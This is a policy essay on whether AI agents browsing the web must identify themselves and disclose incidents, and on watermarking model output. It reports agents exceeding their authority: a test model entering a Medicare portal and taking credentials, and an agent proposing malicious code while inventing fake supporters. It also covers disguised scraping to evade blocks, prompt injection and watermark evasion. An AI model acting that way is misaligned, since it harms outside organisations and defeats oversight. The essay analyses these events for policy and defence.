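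The second step is only partly true. Cloudflare used machine learning to pick out the disguised requests, and Amazon blocked Comet for a time, but both have specialists that a small shop lacks. Guessing who sent a request can also go wrong, and it did on a large scale if Perplexity's account of BrowserBase is correct.

A website can limit load without knowing who is visiting by capping how many pages anyone may request per minute. Fraud is harder to handle this way because a single order can be enough to commit it. But the worst offenders would ignore a duty to identify themselves. Akamai's *AI Pulse* estimates that scrapers built to evade detection produce nearly three times as much traffic as AI bots. Akamai sells defences against these scrapers, so it benefits from a high figure.

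Even if all three steps hold, the fourth doesn't quite follow. A shoe shop may turn away a competitor's staff, but someone reading the price tags doesn't have to announce who employs them. It would be wrong, though, for them to lie when asked or to return in disguise after the owner had told them to leave.

This comparison supports a duty not to deceive a site or evade its refusal, which is narrower than a duty to announce oneself. The conduct Cloudflare describes would breach that duty. Comet's usual user-agent string is harder to judge, because it describes the browser software fairly but doesn't show whether a person is clicking. If Perplexity changed Comet to defeat Amazon's barrier, that was much more like wearing a disguise.

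### The browser analogy

Perplexity's side of the argument also has four steps:

1. The agent does only what its user asks, and the user could do the same by hand.
2. A tool used in this way has its user's permissions.
3. People don't have to tell a website which tools they use.
4. The agent therefore doesn't have to identify itself.

In court, Perplexity compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details at checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has visited the store. Amazon answered that Safari displays pages, whereas Comet's assistant moves through the store by itself under instructions from Perplexity's servers. PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026) reports Perplexity's concern that Amazon's position would let platforms use criminal law to block competing software that their own users had chosen to install.

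The first step is often false of the whole task, even though it is true of each page. A customer could read any one of 400 product pages but would not read all of them in an afternoon.

An older case counts against the second. Power Ventures ran a service that gathered people's social media contacts, and it sent messages through Facebook with its users' consent. In 2016 the same appeals court held the company liable under the CFAA, despite the users' permission, because it carried on after Facebook had told it to stop. The August ruling left that decision standing and distinguished it, partly because the court in 2016 had simply assumed that Power had accessed Facebook's computers.

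The third step doesn't match how browsers behave. They have always sent a name with each request, although the name can be unreliable and users can change it. By custom, software identifies itself by default and people can opt out, which falls short of a right not to disclose which tools they use.

The analogy is more convincing about responsibility than about what a website may want to know. If a customer tells an agent to buy shoes, the customer should pay for them, whatever software placed the order. But Comet's maker receives pictures of pages inside the customer's account, so the website has a reason to ask about that company that doesn't apply to the maker of an ordinary browser.

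### Four hard cases

A screen reader reads a page aloud to a blind visitor. It makes no extra requests and decides nothing, so it creates no load or fraud problem for the site, and identifying itself would reveal the person's disability to every site they opened. A rule that all "automated tools" must identify themselves would therefore be much too broad. An AI agent that gets the same person through a badly designed checkout does choose what to click, but the person's need is the same. If the agent must identify itself, it should name only its operator, which wouldn't reveal the disability because millions of sighted people use the same operator. A site that refuses all agents would still shut this customer out.

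The shop's interest and the customer's conflict most directly when an agent compares prices. Suppose 1,000 people each ask an agent to compare three pairs of shoes one evening. The shop receives 3,000 requests for price pages, about as many as it would receive from one competitor copying part of its catalogue. The owner can't tell the two apart by the number of requests, and so may block 1,000 likely customers. An agent that identified its operator and gave each user a separate code would let the shop avoid this mistake. But some shops would rather nobody compared their prices, and would use the same information to block these agents.

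**An agent that posts reviews** has the weakest case for not identifying itself, because a review is useful only if someone has used the product. Mostly it is other customers who need to know that an agent was involved, and they never see a request's header fields, so the website would have to label the review. The label should distinguish a review the agent composed from one its user dictated.

A researcher auditing a site may need to look like an ordinary visitor. To test whether a shop charges agents more, the researcher has to compare the prices it shows to identified agents with those it shows to everyone else. A rule that required every agent to identify itself, without exceptions, would make this test illegal. An exemption could require the researcher to register the study beforehand with a university or regulator, keep the number of requests low and tell the site afterwards. Registration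 has to come first because fraudsters would also try to claim the exemption.

### What an agent loses by identifying itself

Amazon blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, on 20 September 2026. Constantin reports that Amazon objected to Muse not identifying itself while browsing and said that it appeared to store customers' login details. Meta has said that Muse can't see passwords. Since October, Meta has signed a few of Muse's requests, which partly meets the first objection. This probably won't end the block, because Amazon had asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse altogether.

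TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI, although both companies sign at least some of their agents' requests. Amazon had already added several AI companies' bots to its robots.txt file in 2025, Digiday reported. An operator could reasonably conclude that its agent will complete more purchases if it looks like an ordinary Chrome browser. Browserbase's *Billions of agents, one internet* argues, from the operators' side, that agents must identify themselves if the web is to stay open, but will do so only if websites don't punish them for it.

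The reply is that a shop may choose whom it deals with. That is persuasive for a small shop that can't handle the traffic, but less so for Amazon, which sells its own shopping assistants, including one that buys from other brands on a customer's behalf. Amazon compares shopping agents to delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. But most restaurants don't run a competing app that delivers other restaurants' food. A law could require every agent to identify itself and forbid only the largest marketplaces from refusing agents merely because a competitor made them. Regulators would then have to judge whether a given block was really about security, which would be slow.

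Recognition could also cost the customer money. A shop that knows an agent is visiting could hide a discount from it or put sponsored goods first. If the agent carries proof that its user allows it to spend up to €120, the shop could raise the price of €95 shoes to €119. To prevent this, the shop should have to quote its price first, and the payment company should say only whether the price is within the limit. The shop could still work out the limit by sending repeated quotes. Seven answers are enough to find a limit between €1 and €128 to the nearest euro, much as repeated questions help someone attack a watermark detector. The payment company should therefore accept very few quotes for the same item.

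A hostile website can use prompt injection, placing text on a page that tricks the agent into following the site's instructions instead of its user's. Willison (2025), discussing browser agents such as Comet, wrote that he was used to seeing people underestimate the problem but that this finally seemed to be changing. If agents identify themselves, the site can show the text only to them, or tailor it to one company's agent, and a person who opens the page to investigate will find nothing wrong. Attackers can also show hidden text to every visitor, so identification mainly makes them harder to catch. If the duty to identify allowed it, agents' operators could occasionally fetch a page anonymously and compare it with the version their agent was shown.

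Another question is who decides which agents count as identified. Cloudflare accused Perplexity, judged the evidence and removed Perplexity from a list that many websites rely on. Cloudflare was also helping to write the standard for signatures. Perplexity warned of a "two-tiered internet" in which access depends on whether infrastructure companies have approved your tools. It also complained that Cloudflare had declined to answer questions about the method.

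Perplexity had an obvious interest in saying so, and website owners can still override Cloudflare's choices. Even so, a company with this much influence should publish its evidence, hear the operator's side before removing it from the list, and offer an appeal to someone else. If a law required agents to identify themselves, an operator should be able to comply by publishing its keys and signing its requests, without also needing a place on a private company's list.

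### Do existing disclosure laws protect a website?

Two laws already require some AI systems to disclose that they are AI, but both were written with conversations in mind. Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act covers systems intended to interact directly with "natural persons", meaning human beings. Providers must design these systems so that the people concerned know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

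A shopping agent interacts with the customer who gave it the task, and that customer already knows what it is. The shop's server is not a natural person, and its owner, who reads the log later, has not interacted with the agent in any ordinary sense. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines could not extend the duty to servers.

California's bot disclosure law, passed in 2018, protects companies as well as human beings, but it does not cover an agent that only reads a shop's price pages. The law applies only to someone who uses a bot to mislead another person about its artificial identity, with the aim of deceiving them about the content of a message in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. An agent reading prices sends the shop no such message. The law also defines a bot as an online account whose actions are all, or nearly all, automated. That would exclude the account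 of a customer who lets an agent use it now and then, though it could include an account that existed only to post generated reviews.

A website can therefore rely only on its own terms. Amazon announced a similar rule on its forum for sellers, saying that their agents must clearly identify themselves as automated and stop using its services if it tells them to. Amazon has lawyers to enforce the rule and can close a seller's account. The small shop with the abandoned baskets could copy the wording, but to enforce it, the shop would first have to find out whose agent had broken it.

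In the EU, the agent may have to be identified as an AI if it opens the shop's chat window and asks an employee whether the shoes come in a size 43. If its provider intended it to hold such conversations, Article 50(1) requires the provider to design it so that the employee knows they are talking to an AI system. The same agent could then request 3,000 pages and fill a basket without identifying itself to the shop.

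## What should developers disclose about their agents' traffic and incidents?

If each request carried a signature, the owner of the online shop could identify who asked for the 3,000 pages. The owner still wouldn't know whether the pages were for training a model or answering a customer, or whom to contact if the visits slowed the shop down. A signature is also little help with damage that nobody at the shop has noticed. Operators can supply the missing information by publishing it or writing to the people affected.

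### What a traffic disclosure can contain

| Disclosure | What it allows that a signature does not |
|---|---|
| Stable names and address ranges | Searching old logs for the operator's unsigned visits, and setting rules before its first visit |
| The purpose of each visitor | Refusing visits for training while still appearing in an AI search engine |
| Volumes per site | Comparing the operator's count with the site's own |
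| Compliance with site instructions | Knowing whether robots.txt will keep a visitor out or whether the site needs a firewall |
| An abuse contact | Getting a faulty agent stopped at its source |
| Notice after harm | Learning of a problem that the site's own monitoring missed |

Request volumes can reveal visits that the shop misidentified. If an operator reports 40,000 requests to the shop in November and the shop's log has 55,000 under the operator's name, an impostor may have sent the other 15,000. If the log has only 25,000, then 15,000 of the operator's requests probably looked like something else, such as ordinary browsers. Researchers could also compare these figures across many sites to find which ones receive most of the traffic from AI search.

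### What operators publish now

The largest operators already name their visitors and separate them by purpose. Cloudflare's *Bot reference* sorts some of them as follows:

| Operator | AI crawler | AI search | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User |
| Perplexity | – | PerplexityBot | Perplexity-User |

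OpenAI's documentation for website owners gives GPTBot's full user-agent string and a file of its IP addresses. Site owners can bar GPTBot in robots.txt to signal that OpenAI should not train on their content. Another agent, ChatGPT-User, fetches pages when a person asks ChatGPT a question, and OpenAI warns that robots.txt rules may not apply to it because a user started the visit. Site owners who want to keep out both therefore need a firewall to block ChatGPT-User.

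A shop that advertises in ChatGPT has a fourth bot to manage, OAI-AdsBot, which checks that the page behind an ad complies with OpenAI's policies. OpenAI requires advertisers to allow this bot, and may also use the page to decide when to show the ad.

Google publishes similar details for Google-Agent, so a site can check even the agent's unsigned visits. But an address list helps only if the operator uses only the addresses on it. Perplexity also publishes its addresses, and Cloudflare accused it of sending requests from unlisted ones.

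*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents using public information and correspondence with their developers. It found that developers share far more about their products' features than about safety. Companies had four weeks to correct their entries. According to the index's website, 23 per cent had responded by publication, and only 4 of the 30 with substantive comments. The index covers prominent agents, and smaller developers may publish much less.

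With so few replies, a gap in the index shows only that the team found nothing public. The developer may still have a way to identify its agent, but the shop can't use a method that nobody has described to it. The gap matters most for agents that browse, which work with little human intervention. The AI Agent Index places them in the top two of its five levels of autonomy.

Outside measurements don't replace the operators' own figures. Cloudflare and Akamai can count visits to many thousands of sites, but both sell protection against bots and have to infer who sent undeclared requests. Cloudflare and Perplexity still disagree about who sent the disguised requests that Cloudflare counted. Daily totals from both companies for a few sites would have narrowed that disagreement.

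Every visitor named in the table serves a product or collects data for one. Developers also send agents onto the web while training and testing new models, and some of the worst incidents of 2026 involved such agents.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an internal model without the full safeguards of its public products. It asked the model for government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. The model had trouble finding the figures and gained non-public access to a statistics service run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the model retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, but no individual patients' records.

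Most of the dates below come from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, as reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The last comes from the Guardian, via Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
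| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |

A deadline for notifying victims would have shortened only part of this delay. If OpenAI had written within 72 hours of 12 August, the agency would have heard after 57 days. With a 15-day deadline, it would have heard after 69. For the first 54 days, OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done. It found out through a review of past activity, which it began after a separate intrusion by its agents in July.

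A published name and address range for OpenAI's research agents would probably not have alerted Services Australia to the breach in June, since the agency learned of it from the email. They would have helped the agency find the agent's other visits in its logs once it had a reason to look. An abuse contact would have made no difference before September, because the agency knew of nothing to complain about.

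Even an address list can fail to identify a developer's agents. OpenAI's agents collected statistics from another Australian body, the Institute of Health and Welfare, through other companies' browsing and download services, so checking the address could have led to one of those companies instead of OpenAI.

The agency needed a better notice. OpenAI sent its notice to an inbox that staff checked once a day, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator. Notifying the country's cyber security authorities as well would probably have saved much of that time. The Guardian reported that the acting prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said that Altman did not mention the breach.

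The email was also wrong on an important point. OpenAI wrote on 10 September that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI's public apology 18 days later, gave the fuller account that Gibson quotes, in which the model had retrieved some credentials. An agency that believes its credentials are safe has less reason to change them. Early notices will often contain mistakes, so developers required to send them quickly should also be required to correct them.

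### The test agent on GitHub

In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cyber security exercise 122 times with several models. In ten runs, agents took actions against real people and organisations without AISI's authorisation. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

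In the most serious case, a Claude agent proposed malicious code to a public software project on GitHub. It then invented several people to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. The agents' unsanctioned activity lasted from 25 to 28 July, when a security alert led staff to stop all the runs within an hour. AISI told GitHub about the activity and worked with it to notify the users involved. It published its report on 4 August, a week after the alert, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

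In this case, AISI operated the agent and Anthropic was only the developer, so a list of Anthropic's addresses would not have helped the maintainer. A list of AISI's addresses would have helped only slightly more, because the agent sent some of its traffic through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Signed requests would have had a similar weakness, because an agent that can write and run its own programs can send requests without a signature.

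Anthropic's text detector would probably have been little help to the maintainer, even though the maintainer saw text and code. Volunteers who maintain software are not among the groups that Anthropic lists as eligible to use it, and the watermark is weak in code and short messages. Even a positive result would not have shown that the code was malicious or that the people recommending it did not exist, because many programmers use Claude honestly.

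With an abuse contact, the maintainer could have sent the suspicious messages to Anthropic. If Anthropic had kept searchable records, it might have matched the messages to AISI's account and told AISI to stop the agent, but it would have had to act within three days to beat AISI's own alert. The maintainer protected the project without knowing any of this, by reading the code and rejecting it. The notice afterwards was more valuable to the people the agent had tried to deceive, because it told them they had been dealing with a machine.

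A traffic disclosure is most useful to someone who has noticed an intruder and can't tell whose it is. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, may have been in this position. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July an intrusion of "tens of thousands of automated actions", five days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI mainly blames an internal research model in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. An address list that covered research agents, or a contact who answered at any hour, could have shortened the search for the source.

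### Whom the law requires developers to tell

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

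Neither law requires a developer to tell an organisation harmed by its agent. The organisation couldn't get the report from California's office either, because SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised yearly summary.

Most incidents like the two above would not qualify anyway. SB 53 covers harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths and injuries that result from the theft of a model or the loss of control over one, and models that deceive their own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The Medicare breach injured nobody, and the agent on GitHub deceived people who had no connection to its developer.

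The EU has a similar gap. OpenAI has signed the EU's code for general-purpose AI models, which is separate from the transparency code on marking and detection. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the code OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting incidents, but none for events like the one involving a German wiki that OpenAI had just confirmed.

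Developers therefore decide for themselves when to tell the people affected. OpenAI disclosed six incidents on 16 September and announced a new internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Later that month it said its models had also interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). By early October it had alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity (Ruberry, 2026, *Legal risks mount for OpenAI*). Later in October it disclosed four more incidents, two of which it rated "critical" but had taken months to discover or disclose (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

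OpenAI has since promised to report incidents immediately. Des Viranna, a consultant quoted in Dynamic Business's *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*, welcomed the company's commitments but pointed out that they came "only when a parliament asked for them". Australia's government plans AI safety legislation for 2027, which could include the duty that the American laws lack.

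Such a duty needs a threshold, or website owners would receive a notice about every odd visit. OpenAI's order of priority is a reasonable start. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that the company first notifies organisations whose security controls its models may have bypassed, whose services they may have disrupted, or whose websites they otherwise harmed, including by posting unwanted material, which OpenAI calls "agent spam". A notice should give the times of the visits, the addresses they came from, what the agent read or changed, and a person to call, so that the recipient can check its own logs instead of relying on the developer's summary.

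### Secrecy, privacy and imitation

A developer could object that publishing how many pages it fetches from each site would show competitors which sources it values for training. It can avoid this by giving each owner only the figures for their own site, most of which are already in the owner's log. An owner who learns that a developer fetched half a million pages in a month may ask for payment, but wanting to avoid that request is a weak reason for secrecy.

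Users' privacy deserves more weight. A public count of ChatGPT-User's visits to a small support group's website could reveal that somebody asked about a rare illness on a particular day. Operators could withhold totals below some minimum, such as 1,000 visits a month. Notices can also expose people. OpenAI has had to get users' images removed from hosting sites, and asking a company to delete a private picture means telling it where the picture is. Such a notice should therefore go only to the company that can delete the picture, and OpenAI was right to make its public summaries anonymous.

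Publishing an agent's name makes it easier to imitate, but sites can catch imitators more easily if the developer also publishes the agent's addresses. Research agents are a harder case because a site that recognised one could feed it false answers and spoil the test, or plant text meant to hijack it. The developer could avoid this by publishing the addresses a month late. Services Australia could then have searched its June logs for OpenAI's research agents in July. An automatic search for such visitors in non-public parts of its systems might have found the breach before OpenAI did. Delayed publication wouldn't work for agents that browse through another company's service, unless the developer listed that service's addresses and the times its agents used them.

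### Reports that nobody can check

A victim can compare a notice with its own logs, but it can't learn of incidents that the developer missed or left out. Independent registers have the same problem. The AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* entry dates the Medicare incident to 18 June, the date in the United States, but it relies on published reports and so could not have warned anyone that month.

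AISI's case is easier to check because two organisations examined it. AISI's figures imply that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine runs, and Anthropic's assessment gives the same number. Both studied AISI's runs, so their agreement doesn't rule out something AISI failed to record. AISI also plans an outside review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

A regulator could not find many hidden incidents by inspecting runs at random. If one run in ten million had harmed an outsider, an inspector would need to examine about 30 million to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, and the company reportedly put the cost at more than $500,000 a day. The regulator would do better to start with runs that contacted government systems or met repeated refusals, and to require developers to keep records that make such runs easy to find.

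A developer that searches carefully also risks its reputation. At the parliamentary hearing where OpenAI apologised, Anthropic reported that a review of its own transcripts had found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026)). Anthropic's agents may have behaved better, or its review may have been less thorough, and outsiders cannot tell which. A common rule on which records to keep and how to search them would make the two companies' answers comparable and stop a developer from looking safer simply because it had searched less.

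## Who carries the duty when a model runs outside its developer's control?

A developer can mark outputs, sign requests and search its records only where it controls how its model runs, and often it doesn't. A cloud company may serve the model, or another firm may license it and build it into a product. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone can then run a copy. An agent program can also run on the user's computer while the model behind it runs elsewhere.

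| Situation | Who can mark the output | Who can sign an agent's requests | Who can run a watermark detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cloud company serves the model | The developer, with the cloud company's cooperation | Whoever runs the agent, often the cloud company's customer | The developer |
| Another company licenses the model and runs it | The licensee, with the developer's method or its own | The licensee or its customers | Whoever holds the watermark's key |
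| Anyone can download the weights | The developer before release, then whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the agent | The developer, if it built a mark into the weights |
| An agent program runs on the user's computer | The developer if it hosts the model, otherwise the user | The user, or the program's maker if it manages the keys | The developer, if it marked the text |

Amazon, Google and Microsoft, for example, offer Claude on their clouds. Its text is still watermarked there, but its Content Credentials are less dependable. According to Anthropic, Claude adds them only when it creates a file, and not every cloud service offers file creation.

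Anthropic also warns that marks are less reliable on six older models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, when a customer changes any of three settings that control the randomness of word choice. An advertising firm might change them to get more varied slogans, without meaning to hide anything. Anthropic gives no such warning for its newer models.

### Responsibility under the EU Code

In the EU, a start-up that builds a shopping assistant on someone else's model has to mark the assistant's output. To make this easier, the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* encourages model developers to build in a watermark and have a detector ready before the model goes on the market. The start-up can use both and rely on the developer's test results, but it is still responsible if the mark doesn't work.

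Signatories to the Code normally have to forbid users to remove or tamper with metadata marks. For an open-source system or model, they only have to say in the documentation that leaving the marks intact is good practice. The system still has to mark its output.

Another exception is that signatories must keep the private keys used to sign metadata secret unless the setting makes that impossible, as when the system runs on a user's own computer. An image program that signs its pictures offline has to contain a key, and a skilled user could copy the key and sign anything with it, including a real photograph of the factory fire.

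The exception is realistic, but a signature made with such a key is little better evidence than a claim. Developers could use a separate key for local copies, so that a stolen one would not cast doubt on pictures from their own servers. Checking tools could then show the editor which kind of key signed the file.

### California's licensees and hosting platforms

California rewrote its AI Transparency Act on 30 September 2026, less than two months after the act took effect. The new law, SB 1000, applied immediately and removed the threshold of a million monthly users, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The act now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system publicly accessible in the state. A hobbyist who publishes an image model therefore seems to have the same basic duties as Google, which are to put hidden disclosures in the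 pictures and offer a free checking tool. The hobbyist can meet the second duty by directing users to somebody else's tool that can read the disclosures.

The original *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) was strict about licensees. A provider had to require them by contract to keep the system's ability to add disclosures, and had to revoke the licence within 96 hours of discovering that a licensee had disabled it. SB 1000, whose text CalMatters (2026) publishes, replaced this with a procedure:

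1. The provider tells the licensee about its duties when it grants the licence.
2. If the provider learns that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it breaks the act, it has 72 hours to withdraw permission or send a notice.
3. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and to report which it did.
4. If the licensee does neither, or doesn't report, the provider informs the state's Attorney General.

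The two deadlines add up to seven days, but they start only when the provider discovers the change. Under the law, providers don't have to monitor or investigate their licensees, so a provider that never checks will rarely have to act.

This procedure has little effect on open-weight models, because a developer that lets anyone download its weights usually can't identify who has them. The option of sending a notice still helps open-source developers, because they can't revoke some common licences, such as Apache 2.0. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, argues that technology bills too often assume that one company controls a product's distribution and what happens afterwards. He credits open-source developers with spotting such mismatches in recent Californian debates and getting them changed.

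For downloadable models, California relies more on the websites that host them. From 1 January 2027, a hosting platform may not "knowingly make available" a generative AI system that doesn't place the disclosures the act requires. The definition of a hosting platform has no minimum size, so it could include a university's download page as well as Hugging Face. SB 1000 left this rule unchanged but extended the disclosure duty to small developers, which probably increased the number of models the rule affects.

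How strict the rule will be depends on two phrases, one of which is "knowingly". The act doesn't require platforms to test the models they host, but it doesn't specify whether an emailed complaint counts as knowledge. A cautious platform might remove any model it gets a complaint about, or make every uploader certify that their model complies.

The other phrase, "technically feasible", limits the whole duty, including the requirement that disclosures be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. If nobody can build such a disclosure into a downloadable model, a court could excuse the developer altogether or require the best mark available. Until a court decides, a platform can't be sure which models it may host.

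The act's penalty of $5,000 per violation also applies to hosting platforms, but the provision that counts each day as a separate violation mentions only providers, large online platforms and makers of recording devices. Models that produce only text should be unaffected, since the act doesn't require disclosures in text.

### Watermarks built into the weights

A watermark like SynthID-Text changes how the software running a model picks each word. Anyone who downloads the model and runs it chooses that software, so the developer can't make them keep the watermark. The alternative is to build the watermark into the weights, so that the model itself gives higher probability to the words that carry it.

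Researchers can do this for text, but the mark also has to survive the changes people make to models after downloading them. People compress a model to fit a smaller computer, merge it with another, or fine-tune it (train it further for a particular job). These are ordinary uses, and most of these people are not trying to remove the mark. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) reports a count of almost 200,000 edited models on Hugging Face.

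They tested five watermarks of this kind on Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, with the detector set to flag 5 per cent of unmarked text. Before any changes to the model, the detector found between 81 and 99 per cent of marked texts. Compressing the model made little difference. After fairly brief further training on general web text, the detector found between 9 and 48 per cent. For the worst of the five, it flagged marked text less than twice as often as unmarked text. The researchers concluded that none of the watermarks was durable.

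Later methods have made uneven progress. All of these results use a stricter false positive rate of 1 per cent:

- *MarkTune* (2025) reports that detection fell from 96 per cent to 75 per cent after compression and to 58 per cent after merging.
- Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, raised detection after merging by an average of 25 percentage points over the standard method. Fine-tuning remained a problem. It cut detection from about 98 per cent to between 15 and 25 per cent on the subject of the new training, and to between 28 and 40 per cent on other text.
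- Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, detected nearly all marked texts even after compression. After they fine-tuned the model to follow instructions, the detector still found the mark in all news-style texts but in only 70 per cent of answers to instructions.

The last figure matters most in practice, because most people use a model by giving it instructions. One of the watermarks from the 2025 study did about as well in the same test, but it relies on a component added to the model that a user can disable. If a developer had marked a model with OpenStamp and a stranger had fine-tuned it into a chatbot, the editor would have a fair chance of detecting the chatbot's work.

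The editor would need the developer's help, though. OpenStamp's detector compares how likely the text is under the marked model and under the unmarked original, which the developer has to keep private. The method therefore can't mark a model whose original weights are already public. The detector also has to run the model, which costs money for as long as people want to check texts. A large company could afford this, but a university group might stop when its grant ran out, and nobody else could then read the mark.

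The detector also has no fixed error rate. Bakshi and colleagues explain that the typical score of unmarked text depends on its source, so a threshold that works for news reports may wrongly flag legal letters more often. A company that hosts a model may be able to trace a flagged text to a customer's account, but a positive result doesn't identify someone who runs a downloaded copy, because they need no account.

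These studies concern text, mostly from models that are small by 2026 standards. They can't establish what is feasible for images, which a Californian court would need to know.

### Agents on a home computer

An agent that runs on a customer's own computer, as Perplexity's Comet does, connects to an online shop from the customer's home IP address. If the agent controls the customer's everyday browser, the shop also receives the cookies that keep the customer logged in. The agent may click faster or more regularly than a person, but the shop can only guess from this that it is dealing with an agent.

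The model's developer is poorly placed to identify such an agent. If the developer hosts the model, it receives the agent's calls but doesn't send the agent's requests to the shop, so it can't add anything to those requests. If the model also runs on the customer's computer, the developer may not know the agent exists.

The maker of the agent software writes the code that builds each request, so it can have the program state its name by default, and one update will reach most users. Signing the requests is harder. Users can extract the maker's private key if it is stored in the program, as they could from the offline image program. Signing each request on the maker's servers keeps the key safe but lets the maker see which pages every user opens. An unsigned name is easy to fake or remove, but it would still identify the agents of users who keep the default setting.

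The user chose the agent and gave it the task. In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the appeals court also treated the customer, not the maker of the browser, as the one accessing Amazon's computers. But few customers know what a header field is, and a customer who signed requests with a personal key would be easy to track from site to site.

The maker of the agent software is therefore best placed to carry the duty, by making the program identify itself by default. A user who turns this off for privacy does the shop no harm, but one who does so to get back into a shop that has refused the agent should be responsible for evading the refusal. The model's developer should have the duty only if it also makes the agent. A programmer who assembles her own agent from open-source parts is both maker and user, and there is no company a regulator could turn to instead.

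### Evaders who switch to unmarked models

If the large developers mark their text, people who want to deceive can use a model whose output is unmarked. Gloaguen and colleagues warn that good open models will let malicious users get round any watermarked service. Scharff and colleagues describe open models as close to the state of the art, and fabricating an account of a factory fire doesn't require the best model.

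The duty stops being worthwhile if enough harmful users switch to unmarked models, and how many is enough depends on the duty's benefits and burdens. Suppose people write 1,000 harmful texts a year with marked models, and detectors catch half of them. Each catch adds one unit of benefit, while running the detectors and making false accusations subtract 100 units in total. If nobody switches, the net benefit is 400 units. It falls to zero when 800 texts have moved to unmarked models, because detectors then catch only 100 of the remaining 200.

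Switching from a hosted model to a downloaded one can also do harm, because the company hosting a model can refuse requests and close accounts, and nobody can do this for a downloaded copy. The right-hand column of this table assumes that each text that moves to a downloaded model does extra harm equal to a quarter of the benefit of catching one text. The lower row uses the share of watermarks that survived plain rewriting in Milis and colleagues' test.

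| Share of marked texts that detectors catch | Break-even share, if switching does no extra harm | Break-even share, if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 53% |
| 18% | 44% | 19% |

The figures are invented, but they show that the objection is strongest where detection is already weak.

They also treat everyone who switches alike, but the people most likely to switch are those whom detectors would probably have missed anyway. Suppose careless people write 600 of the 1,000 texts and evaders write the other 400, and detectors catch 90 per cent of the careless people's texts and 18 per cent of the evaders'. Detectors then catch 540 texts from careless people and 72 from evaders. If every evader switches, 40 per cent of the harmful texts move, but detectors lose only 12 per cent of their catches. If 400 of the careless people's texts moved instead, detectors would lose 59 per cent.

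Easy switching weakens the duty more than determined evasion does, because opening another company's unmarked chatbot is easier than installing a model at home. This is a reason to apply the duty to every AI service open to the public, including those that run open-weight models, as Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act does. It is a weaker reason to impose it on everyone who publishes weights.

People who aren't trying to deceive anyone have no reason to switch, so the duty still helps outsiders recognise their texts.

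The evidence on switching is indirect. Gloaguen and colleagues raise the problem but don't measure it. OpenAI's survey of ChatGPT users recorded only intentions and didn't separate deceivers from honest users. Thousands of people bookmarked a tool for removing Claude's watermark, apparently hoping to keep using Claude rather than switch.

OpenAI's decision to mark ChatGPT's text only in the EU allows a better test. Researchers could compare how the use of unmarked models changed inside and outside the EU after October 2026. To study harmful use, they could check whether a growing share of the fake accounts and spam that online platforms remove in Europe comes from unmarked models.
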